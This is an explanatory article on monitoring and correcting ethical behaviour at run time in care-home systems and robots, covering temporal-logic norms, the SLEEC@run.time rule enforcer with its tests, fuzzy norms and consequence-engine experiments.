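# Monitoring and correcting ethical behaviour at run time in distributed and ubiquitous systems

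## What it means to monitor and correct a norm while a system runs

Runtime monitoring means checking a computer system against stated requirements while it is in use. Most work on it concerns technical requirements, for instance that a program never writes to a file after closing it. Smaller and newer work applies the same methods to norms, which are social, legal or ethical rules about what a system should or should not do. Some systems monitored this way also correct themselves by changing their behaviour when they breach a norm or are about to.

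The need is greatest in ubiquitous systems, which consist of many networked devices built into everyday surroundings that sense and act, often without central control. In a care home, for example, pressure mats might lie beside the beds, cameras and motion sensors might cover the rooms and corridors, nurses might carry phones that receive alerts, and a robot might lead residents through their exercises. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a proof of concept with such a robot, in which ARI, a humanoid from PAL Robotics, guides a user through a training session while separate software triggers the actions that ethical rules require.

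Suppose the managers of the home want the system to follow two norms. No camera may be on in a room while its resident has requested privacy, and whenever a resident falls, a nurse must eventually be told.

Testing before the first resident moves in will find many faults, but it cannot cover everything the system will do. *A survey of challenges for runtime verification from advanced application domains* (Sánchez et al., 2019) gives several reasons why testing before release works badly for distributed systems. Different teams build the parts, some parts are closed to inspection, and others join only after the system has gone live. Each device may also run on its own clock, so events on different devices can occur in many orders. Ten events on each of two devices can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a third device with ten events raises the number above five trillion. Mathematical proof has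 a similar difficulty, because the number of states a design can reach soon becomes too large for a method that explores them all.

In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) already thought it "virtually impossible" to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones. They were writing at IBM about corporate computing. A care home has far fewer machines, but no test laboratory reproduces its residents' habits and illnesses.

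A runtime monitor observes only one run of the system, and only the part that has already happened, so a year without a breach does not prove that none will occur later. Monitoring therefore complements testing but does not replace it.

### The task, and the phrase "ethically aligned"

In March 2025, 26 participants, most of them software researchers, met for four days in Shonan, Japan, to discuss how to engineer dependable ubiquitous systems. Tsigkanos, Ghezzi and Hu (2025), who organised the meeting, list the themes they proposed for it in *Engineering Dependable Ubiquitous Systems*. One theme covers the full problem, which is to monitor the running system continuously, detect both anticipated and emergent behaviour that could compromise its dependability or its adherence to ethical values, and counteract that behaviour through self-adaptation. Dependability means that people can justifiably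 rely on the system. The theme was meant to prompt discussion, and the meeting produced a list of open problems rather than a method for solving them.

Anticipated behaviour is what somebody foresaw and could write a rule about, such as a camera coming on at the wrong time. Emergent behaviour arises from the interaction of parts, and nobody specified it for any one of them. For example, the corridor lights might go off at night after two minutes without motion, and the robot might stop when it is too dark to navigate. Both devices work as their makers intended, but together they can leave the robot stopped in a dark corridor while a resident waits for it.

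Another theme on the organisers' list mentions "ethically-aligned behaviors". The phrase almost certainly comes from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations from IEEE, the largest professional organisation of engineers. IEEE published drafts in December 2016 and December 2017 and the first edition in 2019. The opening sentence, which the Shonan report repeats almost word for word, calls for social and political guidelines to keep autonomous and intelligent systems "human-centric". *Ethically Aligned Design* defines a system as aligned if it conforms to a society's defined values and ethical principles, and it uses "ethical" to cover social fairness, environmental sustainability and self-determination as well as morality in the narrow sense. Its eight general principles include human rights, well-being, transparency, accountability and "data agency", which is people's control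 over their own data.

Committees of volunteers wrote *Ethically Aligned Design* by consensus, so it contains guidance but no test results. Its chapter on embedding values in machines is still useful because it treats breaches of a system's norms as unavoidable, both during testing and afterwards. It advises designers to pick out a few strict rules and add fail-safe components that continuously check for breaches of them and disable or restrict the system when one occurs. The chapter also notes that norms change. A system that passed every test at release can therefore breach a norm that the community adopts later.

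### Traces, properties and verdicts

To check a norm by machine, engineers need a record of what the system did. They call this record a trace: the sequence of events of a running system, in order. One night in the care home might leave this trace for room 12:

- 21:00:00, resident requests privacy
- 21:00:01, camera off
- 02:14:00, fall detected
- 02:17:10, nurse acknowledges alert

A property is a condition that a trace satisfies or violates. Mathematically, it is the set *P* of all acceptable traces, where each trace runs on without end because nobody plans to switch the system off. A monitor is a component that reads the trace as it grows. At any moment it has only a finite beginning, *u*, and it gives one of three verdicts:

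- satisfied, if every possible continuation of *u* lies in *P*;
- violated, if no possible continuation of *u* lies in *P*;
- not yet decided, in all other cases.

The privacy norm is a safety property, which means every violation is final and can be detected after finitely many events. If the camera in room 12 comes on at 23:00 while the request stands, the monitor reports a violation at 23:00, and switching the camera off at 23:01 does not undo it. While the home stays open, the monitor can never report "satisfied", only that no violation has occurred so far, because the camera might still come on another night.

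The fall norm, by contrast, is a liveness property. It requires that something eventually happens, so no finite trace violates it. If no nurse has been told ten hours after a fall, that is clearly unacceptable, but the norm as worded is not violated because a nurse could still be told later. The monitor can never report "satisfied" either, because another fall may happen. Its verdict therefore stays "not yet decided" forever, which is of no use to the residents.

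Adding "within 5 minutes" turns the fall norm into a safety property. The trace now violates the norm as soon as the clock passes 02:19:00 without a nurse having been told. The monitor needs a timer to detect this, because an unsent message produces no event. Somebody also has to choose the time limit. A sixty-minute limit would be just as easy to check, but it would allow a resident to be left on the floor for an hour.

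### The norms in temporal logic

Engineers commonly write such properties in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. Its basic operators are these:

- □*p*, "always *p*": *p* holds now and at every later point.
- ◇*p*, "eventually *p*": *p* holds now or at some later point.
- *p* U *q*, "*p* until *q*": *q* holds now or at some later point, and *p* holds at every point before that.

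With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the care home's norms become:

- □(privacy → ¬camera)
- □(fall → ◇told)
- □(fall → ◇≤5 min told)

The last two lines state the fall norm, first without its deadline and then with it. Writing norms this way exposes details that are easy to miss in ordinary language. Under the first formula, a camera that is running when the resident presses the privacy button breaches the norm at that instant. A workable version would give the camera a second or two to shut down.

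The operator U ("until") is too strong for a norm that keeps a camera off after a resident's request until the resident withdraws it. The formula *p* U *q* is true only if *q* eventually happens. Under □(request → (¬camera U withdrawal)), a resident who never withdraws the request would therefore put the system in breach, even if no camera ever came on. The usual remedy is a weaker operator, W, which does not require *q* to happen. The formula *p* U *q* is equivalent to *p* W *q* together with ◇*q*, a safety property plus a liveness property. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property splits in this way, so a designer can always separate the part of a norm that a monitor may catch being broken from the part that it cannot.

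Temporal logic may not be the right language for ethics. Participants at Shonan noted that its standard forms capture nuanced ethical concepts poorly, and Tsigkanos and colleagues mention deontic-like logics, which deal with obligation, permission and prohibition, as a possible alternative. Exceptions are particularly difficult to handle. For example, the formula □(privacy → ¬camera) does not distinguish a stranger who switches on the camera to spy from a nurse who switches it on because she has heard a cry. Distribution adds a more technical problem, because a monitor may be unable to determine which of two events came first when devices share no clock.

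### From a verdict to a correction

A verdict helps the resident only if it leads to action. The standard design for this comes from Kephart and Chess, who proposed attaching a managing program to each component of a computer system. The managing program monitors the component, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes the plan, drawing on shared knowledge throughout. The design later became known as the MAPE-K loop, from the initials of the four activities and knowledge. Kephart and Chess had installation, tuning, repair and defence against attacks in mind, and their paper presents a vision without an experiment. The loop is not specific to ethics, but a designer can put norms into the shared knowledge.

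In the earlier example of the fall in room 12, the shared knowledge contains both norms, the list of nurses on duty, the state of their phones, and the resident's 21:00 privacy request.

1. Monitor. At 02:14:00 the pressure mat registers a weight that does not move, and the bed is empty. The program combines the two signals into the event "fall" and starts a five-minute timer. The alert system sends a message to the phone of the nearest nurse.
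2. Analyse. By 02:16:00 no acknowledgement has arrived. The nurse's phone last contacted the network at 02:05, so the message has probably not reached her. Without a change, the system will breach the fall norm at 02:19:00.
3. Plan. The program compares its options. It could resend the message, alert a second nurse, or switch on the camera to see how badly the resident is hurt. The camera would breach the privacy norm, and resending to a dead phone is pointless. It selects the second nurse.
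4. Execute. The message goes out, and the second nurse acknowledges it at 02:17:10. The program records that the first phone is unreliable, and the next pass through the loop starts from that knowledge.

In this example, the loop intervened at 02:16:00, while the monitor's verdict was still "not yet decided". If it had waited for "violated", it would have acted too late to keep the norm, because a breach of a safety property cannot be undone. Correction after a breach can only limit the harm. To prevent a breach, the loop must therefore act on a prediction, which may be wrong.

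Another hazard, seen in the planning step, is that a correction for one norm can break another. Any program is also limited in what it can bring about. It can block a command to a camera, but it cannot make a nurse walk to room 12. Tsigkanos and colleagues stress that people in assistive care act as monitors, analysts and decision-makers, and that they may disregard the system's recommendations. Monitoring also uses resources, and Kephart and Chess already expected that applying checks at all the necessary points without overloading the system would be a challenge.

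### From principle to sensor

No device can measure dignity or autonomy. IEEE therefore considers it more realistic to build norms into machines than values, since people's behaviour makes norms observable. Its own example is the norm that a machine should not stand too close to people. Before a robot can follow it, somebody has to decide what distance counts as "too close". Every norm passes through a chain of this kind, and something can go missing at each link. For the privacy norm the chain looks like this:

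| Link | Content | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| From principle to rule | "People control their own data" becomes "no camera on while privacy is requested" | Microphones and motion sensors also collect data about the resident |
| From rule to measurable condition | "Privacy is requested" becomes "the resident has pressed the button" | A resident who asks aloud, or who cannot work the button, has made no request as far as the system is concerned |
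| From condition to sensor | "The camera is on" becomes "the camera's status message reads *on*" | The message can arrive late or not at all, or it can be false |

The fall norm has the same problem. It requires that a nurse be told, but what gets checked is whether a phone has received a message, and the phone may be in a locker. The care home's system should therefore count only an acknowledgement, though even then a half-asleep nurse may tap the screen without taking in the message.

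A monitor's verdict applies only to the bottom of the chain, so the monitor can run for a year without reporting a violation while a microphone records every word in room 12. Engineers can address losses at the sensor link by technical means, such as measuring the camera's network traffic to check its status messages. Losses higher up don't appear in the trace, so somebody has to ask people about them. IEEE recommends empirical research into the norms of the particular community, down to the single nursing home. It recommends that this research represent vulnerable groups as well as the dominant one and continue for as long as the system is in service.

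### Broken rules and unusual behaviour

The breaches described so far all broke a written rule, but anomaly detection does not need one. A program learns or is given the usual pattern of events and flags any departure from it. If the resident of room 12 gets up at seven every morning and one day there is still no movement at ten, the program raises an alert, even though no norm forbids sleeping late.

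Anomaly detection flags unusual behaviour and rule checking flags violations, so the two methods can give different results. If a camera has streamed through every privacy request since it was installed, an anomaly detector trained on those nights will never flag it, but a rule would catch it on the first night. The detector might also flag a resident's birthday party, which is highly unusual but breaks no rule.

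False alarms are the other weakness. If 40 residents each cause 200 harmless events a day and the detector flags 1% of them, the staff receive 80 false alarms daily, or one every 18 minutes. Nurses who get that many will soon stop looking at their phones, which puts the fall norm at risk too.

Designers accept these drawbacks because nobody can write a rule against an interaction that nobody foresaw. An anomaly detector might still notice that the robot now stands still in the corridor for far longer than it used to. A partial alternative is to write a rule about the result and leave the cause open. "Every resident who calls for help gets it within ten minutes" would expose the robot in the dark corridor, whatever had stopped it. At Shonan, Michele Loreti of the University of Camerino presented a logic that can express properties of single devices and of the whole collection. Rules about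 the whole still require somebody to know which results matter. An anomaly detector does not, but it only flags unusual events. Someone then has to decide whether the flagged event was a breach, and a system that corrects itself on the strength of the flag alone may interfere with something harmless, such as a birthday party.

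## A care robot with a separate layer that enforces ethical rules

In foreseeable situations, a written rule removes the need to judge whether unusual behaviour is also wrong. But ethical rules are hard to write down because almost all have exceptions. SLEEC@run.time, the system used in the ARI demonstration, uses rules that list their exceptions in order.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* sets the system in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes, who must follow a strict diet and a training programme. The robot shows each exercise on its tablet, counts repetitions with its camera and reminds patients of their meals. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends heart rate, activity and glucose trends to the robot. Nine rules cover the start of a training session, the training itself, meals, and requests for food or patients' data. One forbids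 the robot to share medical data with unauthorised people. Another lets it wake a patient for a meal, but not during REM sleep.

The robot's control program carries out its mission, while a separate ethical layer reads the sensor data and intervenes when a rule applies. Designers can therefore change a rule without modifying the control program, and the control program can use any planning method, including one that learns from data.

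### From a principle to a rule with exceptions

SLEEC stands for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". Townsend, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York introduced SLEEC rules in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (2022). They distinguish a principle, which is a general idea such as dignity that applies across many areas of life, from a rule, which specifies what one kind of machine should do in one setting. In adult care, respect for dignity can mean addressing users by the title they prefer, or letting them make their own tea if they want to.

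Developers turn principles into rules in five stages. They first list the principles that matter in the setting, then match them to what the machine can do to get a first set of simple rules. Next they look for concerns these rules raise. They then identify conflicts and resolve the ones they can. Finally, they label the rules, assess their effects and add exceptions, which Townsend and colleagues call defeaters.

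One rule from this work governs when a nursing home robot opens the curtains. If the user asks it to open them, it does so unless she is undressed. If she is undressed, it refuses and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. The first exception comes from a conflict somebody noticed between the user's wishes and her privacy, and the second from a conflict between her privacy and her health.

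The developers also need something observable to stand in for each principle, which Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) call a proxy in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. For example, the user's assent can be a proxy for autonomy, and a robot can detect it through voice recognition. If the developers cannot find a stable combination of capabilities and rules, the paper says they should stop, because current technology cannot give them a robot that meets people's expectations.

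Rules that look harmless individually can conflict. Calinescu and colleagues give an example from ALMI, a project that built a prototype home robot for a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within four minutes when the robot finds someone on the floor, but if that person does not assent, the robot must not call for four minutes. If someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, the robot cannot obey both rules, because the smoke rule requires a call by minute three and the fall rule forbids one until minute four. Cutting the ban to one minute removes the conflict.

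Software can find such clashes before the robot goes into service. The toolkit SLEEC-TK translates the rules into a formal notation for timed events and checks every pair for conflicts and redundancies. LEGOS-SLEEC checks the whole rule set together, and also looks for gaps that would let harmful behaviour through and for rules so strict that the robot could no longer do its job. Kolyakov and colleagues report in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) that the tool's components proved effective and usable in nine case studies.

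These tools can check only against the concerns that people have given them. Townsend and colleagues describe their process as a proof of concept, and they do not expect discussion among the people involved to settle every conflict. Discussion may reveal deeper disagreement than anyone suspected, and people may have to live with some moral conflicts.

### From a sensor reading to a robot task

The developers of SLEEC@run.time describe the robot's situation as a point in an "ethics state space". This space contains only what matters ethically about the robot and its surroundings, so the wear on a motor has no place in it. They divide it into three regions:

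- In the ethics-respectful region, no rule applies at the moment.
- In the ethics-critical region, the conditions of at least one rule hold, and the robot can return to the respectful region by doing what the rule requires.
- In the ethics-disregarding region, the behaviour is unacceptable and there is no way back. The robot can end up here because it has no rules, because its rules have a gap, or because it fails to do what a rule requires.

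The system can enter the "critical" region in ordinary situations. A patient who rests between two exercises puts it there, because a rule then requires the robot to show the next exercise. The enforcer, the component that applies the rules, acts as soon as a rule's conditions hold, and a breach occurs only if the robot then fails to do what the rule requires.

The scheme is weak at the border between the respectful and the disregarding region. If the rules have a gap, no rule applies, and the enforcer cannot distinguish this from a situation in which nothing is wrong. The developers therefore assume that the people who wrote the rules left no gaps, but the software cannot test this assumption.

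Suppose a patient stops after six of ten repetitions. A module called the probe collects the repetition count and the motion data from the robot. Another module turns these readings into statements that are true or false, in this case "the user is not exercising" and "the user did fewer repetitions than expected". Each statement needs a threshold. For "the room is too warm", the developers chose 26 °C.

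The enforcer passes the statements to a server that holds the rules as an abstract state machine, a formal program model that engineers can analyse and run. The server evaluates all the rules at once and returns an obligation, in this case to encourage the user. Another module translates the obligation into tasks, perhaps a spoken sentence and a message on the tablet. The robot's behaviour manager carries out these tasks, which override whatever it had planned. Together, these steps form a MAPE-K loop, with the rules as part of its knowledge.

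Developers can also use the state machine to specify which obligations must never occur together. For example, they declare that the robot must never be required to open and close the same door at once, and the analysis tools search for situations in which it would be.

### One rule, case by case

The rule for training time, S2, shows how much depends on the order of the exceptions. In plain words it runs:

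- When the patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and then shows the next exercise,
- unless she has fallen short of the expected repetitions, in which case it encourages her,
- unless it has encouraged her before, in which case it asks her on the tablet how she wants to go on,
- unless the exercises have caused her physical problems, in which case it suspends the session, tells her so and alerts the nurse.

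In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) explain "unless" with an example about a meeting. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that she attends if she is not in Rome. It does not mean that she stays away if she is, because she might join remotely. Adding a clause that begins with "in which case" specifies what happens when she is in Rome. Troquard and colleagues then nest each exception inside the previous one, so that a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones apply.

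Let *c*₀ stand for "it is training time and the user is not exercising", *c*₁ for "fewer repetitions than expected", *c*₂ for "already encouraged" and *c*₃ for "physical problems". With ∧ for "and", S2 becomes:

- *c*₀ ∧ ¬*c*₁ → show the next exercise
- *c*₀ ∧ *c*₁ ∧ ¬*c*₂ → encourage
- *c*₀ ∧ *c*₁ ∧ *c*₂ ∧ ¬*c*₃ → ask on the tablet
- *c*₀ ∧ *c*₁ ∧ *c*₂ ∧ *c*₃ → suspend the session and alert the nurse

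The program template that the developers print, which they call a rule constructor, has this form for two exceptions, and S2 needs one line more. If the user is exercising, *c*₀ is false and S2 requires nothing. If *c*₀ is true, eight combinations remain:

| Fewer repetitions than expected? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | What S2 selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | show the next exercise |
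| no | no | yes | **show the next exercise** |
| no | yes | no | show the next exercise |
| no | yes | yes | **show the next exercise** |
| yes | no | no | encourage |
| yes | no | yes | **encourage** |
| yes | yes | no | ask on the tablet |
| yes | yes | yes | **suspend and alert the nurse** |

The patient has a physical problem in four of the eight rows (in bold), and the nurse hears of it in only one. If a patient completes all ten squats but hurts her knee on the last, *c*₁ is false because she has done everything the programme required. The rule therefore does not check for a physical problem, and the robot waits a minute and shows her the next exercise.

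The developers want the robot to respond proportionately, so it checks for physical problems only after encouragement has failed. This order avoids needless interruptions and helps to distinguish a patient who has lost motivation from one who is in pain. The developers write that severe physical problems belong in the robot's default mission logic, outside the SLEEC rules.

This is a reasonable division of labour, but it has two problems. First, the argument about proportion fits a patient who stops early, but not the patient with the sore knee, who needs no encouragement and so can never trigger the exception that would call the nurse. Second, tasks from the enforcer override tasks the robot had already planned. If the mission logic has planned a pause and S2 then selects "show the next exercise", the ethical layer could cancel the safer choice. Designers who rely on the mission logic for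 severe cases have to make sure it can also suppress the rule.

Another reading of "unless" would have avoided the problem. Troquard and colleagues mention in a footnote that the exceptions can be bracketed so that a physical problem alone triggers the last one. Calinescu and colleagues describe their version of the rule language in a similar way, with the outermost exception deciding when several apply. So two teams could start from the same English sentence and build robots that respond differently to the sore knee.

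Switching to the other reading everywhere would cause problems with other rules. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for a firefighting drone. When its camera starts, the drone sounds an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it flies home, unless the temperature is above 35 °C, in which case the rule requires nothing. Heat is a sign of fire, and the temperature exception is meant to stop the drone from leaving when there is a fire to deal with. With nested exceptions, a drone near a fire with nobody around sounds its alarm, whereas under the other reading the heat alone would cancel the alarm.

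The safer remedy is to rewrite S2. A separate rule could suspend the session whenever the patient has a physical problem, and S2 could apply only to patients who have none. Both changes are necessary because the server evaluates all rules in parallel. With the new rule alone, the patient would learn that the session is over and also see the next exercise.

### What the tests measured

The developers checked the content of the rules by interviewing four academics who work in fields related to computer science and have published on SLEEC methods. The four found the rules generally clear and correct and suggested improvements. One proposed an additional rule for patients who complain of being tired during an exercise. They disagreed about why the robot should withhold data when a patient has not consented. Two saw this as respect for the patient's autonomy, while a third saw it as a legal requirement,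 and the developers followed the third. No patient, nurse or physiotherapist took part, although they are the people most likely to know how exercise sessions go in practice.

The developers tested the software on 750 cases with random values for all the conditions. For each case, they worked out from the rules which obligation the system should select, and the system selected that obligation every time.

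That is good evidence that the software follows the rules, but it cannot show that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the same rules. In a test case with full repetitions and a physical problem, "show the next exercise" counted as the correct answer. Another example is the rule for the start of training, which says the robot should ask whether the door may stay open when a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm. As printed, the rule also says the robot should do nothing if "permission was not asked". Taken literally, this means the robot would ask for permission only after it had already asked. The wording is probably a mistake for "already asked", but a test that takes its answers from the rule would not reveal it.

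The tests also bypassed the sensors. They used a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4, in place of the care robot, and a program on it supplied the conditions as if the robot had perceived them. The 750 matches therefore don't measure how often a camera would miscount squats or miss a patient's pain. "Physical problems" is surely one of the hardest conditions in the rule set to detect.

An obligation reached the robot an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and 104 milliseconds at most. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of this, and most of the rest went into passing messages and preparing data. At this scale the delay is not a concern, because the robot lets patients rest for a minute between exercises.

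To test how the size of a rule set affects evaluation time, the developers generated 110 artificial sets, with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each. Evaluation time grew almost with the square of the total number of clauses (the fitted exponent was 2.07), so doubling the clauses made evaluation take about four times as long. It stayed below 300 milliseconds in roughly half of the combinations of rule count and clauses per rule. For a set about as large as the biggest published example they compared, which has 39 rules for a car, it averaged 15 milliseconds.

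This growth is mild compared with the theoretical worst case. Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every set. The enforcer has an easier task because the monitor reports which conditions are true at each step. The hard computations arise before release, when engineers want to know what the rules imply in every possible situation.

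Finally, the developers connected the enforcement layer to the ARI humanoid and ran S2 on it. The robot showed the exercises and asked the user how to go on when the rule required it. This shows that the layer can control a real care robot. The demonstration was not a trial with patients, so it is still unknown whether anyone trains better, feels more respected or comes to less harm under the nine rules.

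The rule language can express delays and deadlines, but the ARI prototype does not implement them. S2 therefore loses its one-minute rest. The omission matters more for the mealtime rule, under which the robot should gently wake a sleeping patient and alert a nurse if this has not worked within five minutes. As with the fall norm in the care home, the obligation is enforceable only with a deadline. Without one, the robot could keep trying to wake the patient for an hour without alerting a nurse.

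### Fixed rules and changing values

Even a complete and well-tested rule set might be the wrong approach. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) object that most current methods, including SLEEC rules, settle ethical questions before the system goes into service. This works only if people's expectations are stable, similar from person to person, and foreseeable. In their view, expectations are none of these. Gianluca Filippone worked on both SLEEC@run.time and this paper, so the objection comes partly from inside the project.

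Autili and colleagues build on a distinction by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Hard ethics consists of the non-negotiable limits that law, regulation and safety impose. Soft ethics concerns the choices that remain within those limits, where several courses of action may be defensible. In their example of a drone that monitors the environment, airspace rules belong to hard ethics. Soft ethics covers how far the drone may disturb wildlife or intrude on nearby residents' privacy to get better data, and the answer may change with the season, the place and the mood of the community.

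The underlying difficulty is called ethical uncertainty. Designers cannot fully observe what people will expect, the expectations depend on the situation, and even an explicit requirement may allow several interpretations. More interviews would tell designers more about what people expect, but would not remove the ambiguity in the requirements. For example, two patients can agree that the robot should respect them and still disagree about whether cheerful encouragement is respectful.

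Autili and colleagues therefore want designers to specify less of the system's behaviour and more of how it learns people's preferences, revises them, notices conflicts and stays within the hard limits. When preferences clash, the system should negotiate a compromise at run time among the people it affects. Existing automated negotiation software mostly deals with prices, but privacy and wildlife have no common price. The negotiation also raises ethical questions, such as who may take part and who speaks for those who are absent. Autili and colleagues say they offer a research agenda, not a concrete solution.

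The objection to fixed rules applies only partly to SLEEC@run.time, because some of its rules already respond to individual wishes. The robot encourages a tired patient unless she prefers to exercise in silence, and the door is closed for a patient who cares about privacy. Experts can also revise the rules and upload the new version while the rest of the system keeps running, so the robot could receive a corrected S2 without a new control program. The architecture allows this in the middle of a session, although this was not tested.

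The rules account for a preference only if somebody foresaw it and wrote a condition for it. De Sanctis and colleagues state that SLEEC rules reflect socially recognised values and do not encode individual preferences or personal moral judgments. Rule updates suit slow changes, such as a new law or a recurring complaint, because an expert has to notice the problem, rewrite the rule and run the analysis again. They are too slow to help when two patients sharing a warm training room disagree about the door. The rules refer to "the user" and her consent, and do not specify what to do when there are two users.

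An expert could add a rule, for instance that the door closes if anybody asks for privacy. This would settle the conflict in advance in favour of one side, which Autili and colleagues would object to, but patients and staff could know the rule beforehand, and the analysis tools could check it against all the others. A compromise that the robot negotiates on the spot has neither advantage unless someone works out how to check it at run time, which is one of the problems on Autili and colleagues' own agenda.

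For a rehabilitation centre, revisable rules seem the better choice today because the alternative does not yet exist. Distinguishing between hard and soft ethics would still improve them. At present, the ban on sharing data without consent and the advice to encourage a tired patient belong to the same rule set and have equal force. If patients could adjust some rules, the system would have to distinguish these from the rules they may not change. SLEEC@run.time mentions negotiation between user and robot as a possible extension, and the declarations about obligations that must never occur together could form part of the hard limits on that negotiation.

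### Degrees of dress and distress

A smaller step towards individual values is to keep the rules but change how their conditions work. S2 treats "physical problems" as either true or false, and the curtain rule does the same with "undressed" and "highly distressed". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) replaces such conditions with degrees between 0 and 1, using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Inverardi also co-developed SLEEC@run.time.

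The user herself assigns each kind of clothing a value that counts towards being dressed. In the example, a dress counts 1, a nightgown 0.8, trousers 0.5, a T-shirt 0.4 and a hat 0.1, and she considers herself dressed at 0.8 or more. A T-shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so the robot may open the curtains, but a T-shirt alone is not enough. A second item with the same value adds nothing, so a person wearing several pairs of socks does not count as dressed.

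Distress depends on age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each reading belongs to some degree to categories such as low, medium and high. A heart rate can be partly medium and partly high, for example. A table of rules assigns a level of distress to each combination of categories, and the system averages over the rules:

*D* = Σ *Dᵢwᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *Dᵢ* is the level that rule *i* assigns (0.2 for low distress, 0.5 for medium, 0.8 for high), and *wᵢ* is the smallest of the four degrees to which the readings fit the rule. In the worked example, *D* is 0.635, which is above the 0.6 threshold for high distress, so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed.

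The decision in this example also depends heavily on the threshold. If only medium and high rules apply, a score of 0.635 means that the medium rules carry 55% of the weight and the high rules 45%. By the formula alone, the high rules would prevail only above 0.65. Assadi and Inverardi set the threshold at 0.6 because, in their example, the high region dominates above that value. Since the final decision is still yes or no, a threshold a few hundredths higher would have kept the curtains closed and protected the user's privacy.

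An advantage of fuzzy conditions is that people can see the threshold and argue about it. The clothing values belong to one user and can change when she changes her mind, which meets a small part of what Autili and colleagues ask for. The distress score is less personal and can be wrong, since heart rate also rises with exercise. So far the method exists only as a worked example and has not been tested on a robot or with users. It also wouldn't help the patient with the sore knee. Even if S2 rated her pain at 0.9, it would still show her the next exercise, because she finished her repetitions and the rule doesn't use the score.

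## Robots that simulate an action before taking it

The care robot's written rules apply to current conditions, such as a patient having stopped exercising. To prevent an accident, a robot must also predict the outcomes of its actions. A component called a consequence engine simulates each action the robot could take, scores the outcomes for everyone affected and passes the scores to the robot's controller.

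Ronald Arkin proposed a forerunner of this idea, an "ethical governor" for military robots, which vetoes actions that break ethical constraints. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, object that such a layer can only evaluate actions the controller proposes. If a person is walking towards a hole and the controller proposes only waiting or driving on, vetoing these actions will not save the person. The robot needs a third option and a way to recognise that it is better.

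### Thirty simulated actions every half second

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) illustrates the scoring with an example in which a robot and a person are both near a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls |
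| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls |

The norm is a rule for choosing from this table. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest score for the person. Here the robot goes right and bumps into her, although standing still would have been safer for the robot. The rule resembles Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Winfield and colleagues do not claim that an ethicist would call such a robot ethical.

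They tested the idea with small wheeled robots called e-pucks in a 220 by 180 cm arena. The hole was a virtual square with sides of 60 cm. One robot, the rescuer, had a consequence engine. Another stood in for the person and drove straight at the hole, which it could not detect. But it swerved to avoid obstacles, so the rescuer could save it by getting in its way.

The engine ran every 0.5 seconds. Its simulator was about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of events in each cycle. Winfield and colleagues used this to test about 30 candidate actions, simulating each one 10 seconds ahead. Each action was a move to a point on a six-by-five grid around the hole and the rescuer's goal.

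Simulating further ahead would have left fewer candidate actions, for instance 15 with a horizon of 20 seconds. But a short horizon delays the warning. The stand-in covered 70 cm in 10 seconds, so the engine could not predict a fall until the stand-in was about 70 cm from the hole.

With 30 destinations to score, the engine had to use a formula. It gave higher scores to destinations closer to the rescuer's goal and penalised any that would take the rescuer into the hole. When the simulation showed that the stand-in was in danger, a second, stronger term raised the scores of moves towards the stand-in.

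### One robot in danger, then two

On its own, the rescuer reached its goal in every run without entering the hole. With one stand-in present, in every run it left its route, made the stand-in swerve away from the hole and then continued to its goal. Winfield and colleagues do not report the number of runs.

A tracking system in the laboratory supplied the positions of both robots, the experimenters programmed in the location of the hole, and the simulations ran on a laptop. The trials therefore tested how the robot chooses an action, not whether it could recognise a hole or a person with its own sensors.

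The experimenters then added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield (2014) reports 33 runs in the blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*. The rescuer saved one stand-in during 16 runs, both during 3 and neither during 14. Those 14 failures are surprising because, according to Winfield, the rescuer clearly had time to save one. Videos of the runs showed the rescuer starting towards one stand-in, turning towards the other and arriving too late for either.

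The robot can turn back and forth between the two stand-ins because its options are so evenly matched. With the numbers from the table, a move towards the first stand-in gives outcomes of 4 and 10, and a move towards the second gives 10 and 4. A slight difference in position or timing can then decide between them. The engine also keeps no memory of its last choice, so it gives no preference to finishing a rescue that the robot has begun, and another slight difference half a second later can turn the robot around. In one run, the rescuer had detected danger to both stand-ins by 5.7 seconds after the start, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance to save either, though the engine had time to choose again about ten times in between.

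The successes were also due to chance. The robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same time, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one stand-in first, and the rescuer reached it before the tie could arise.

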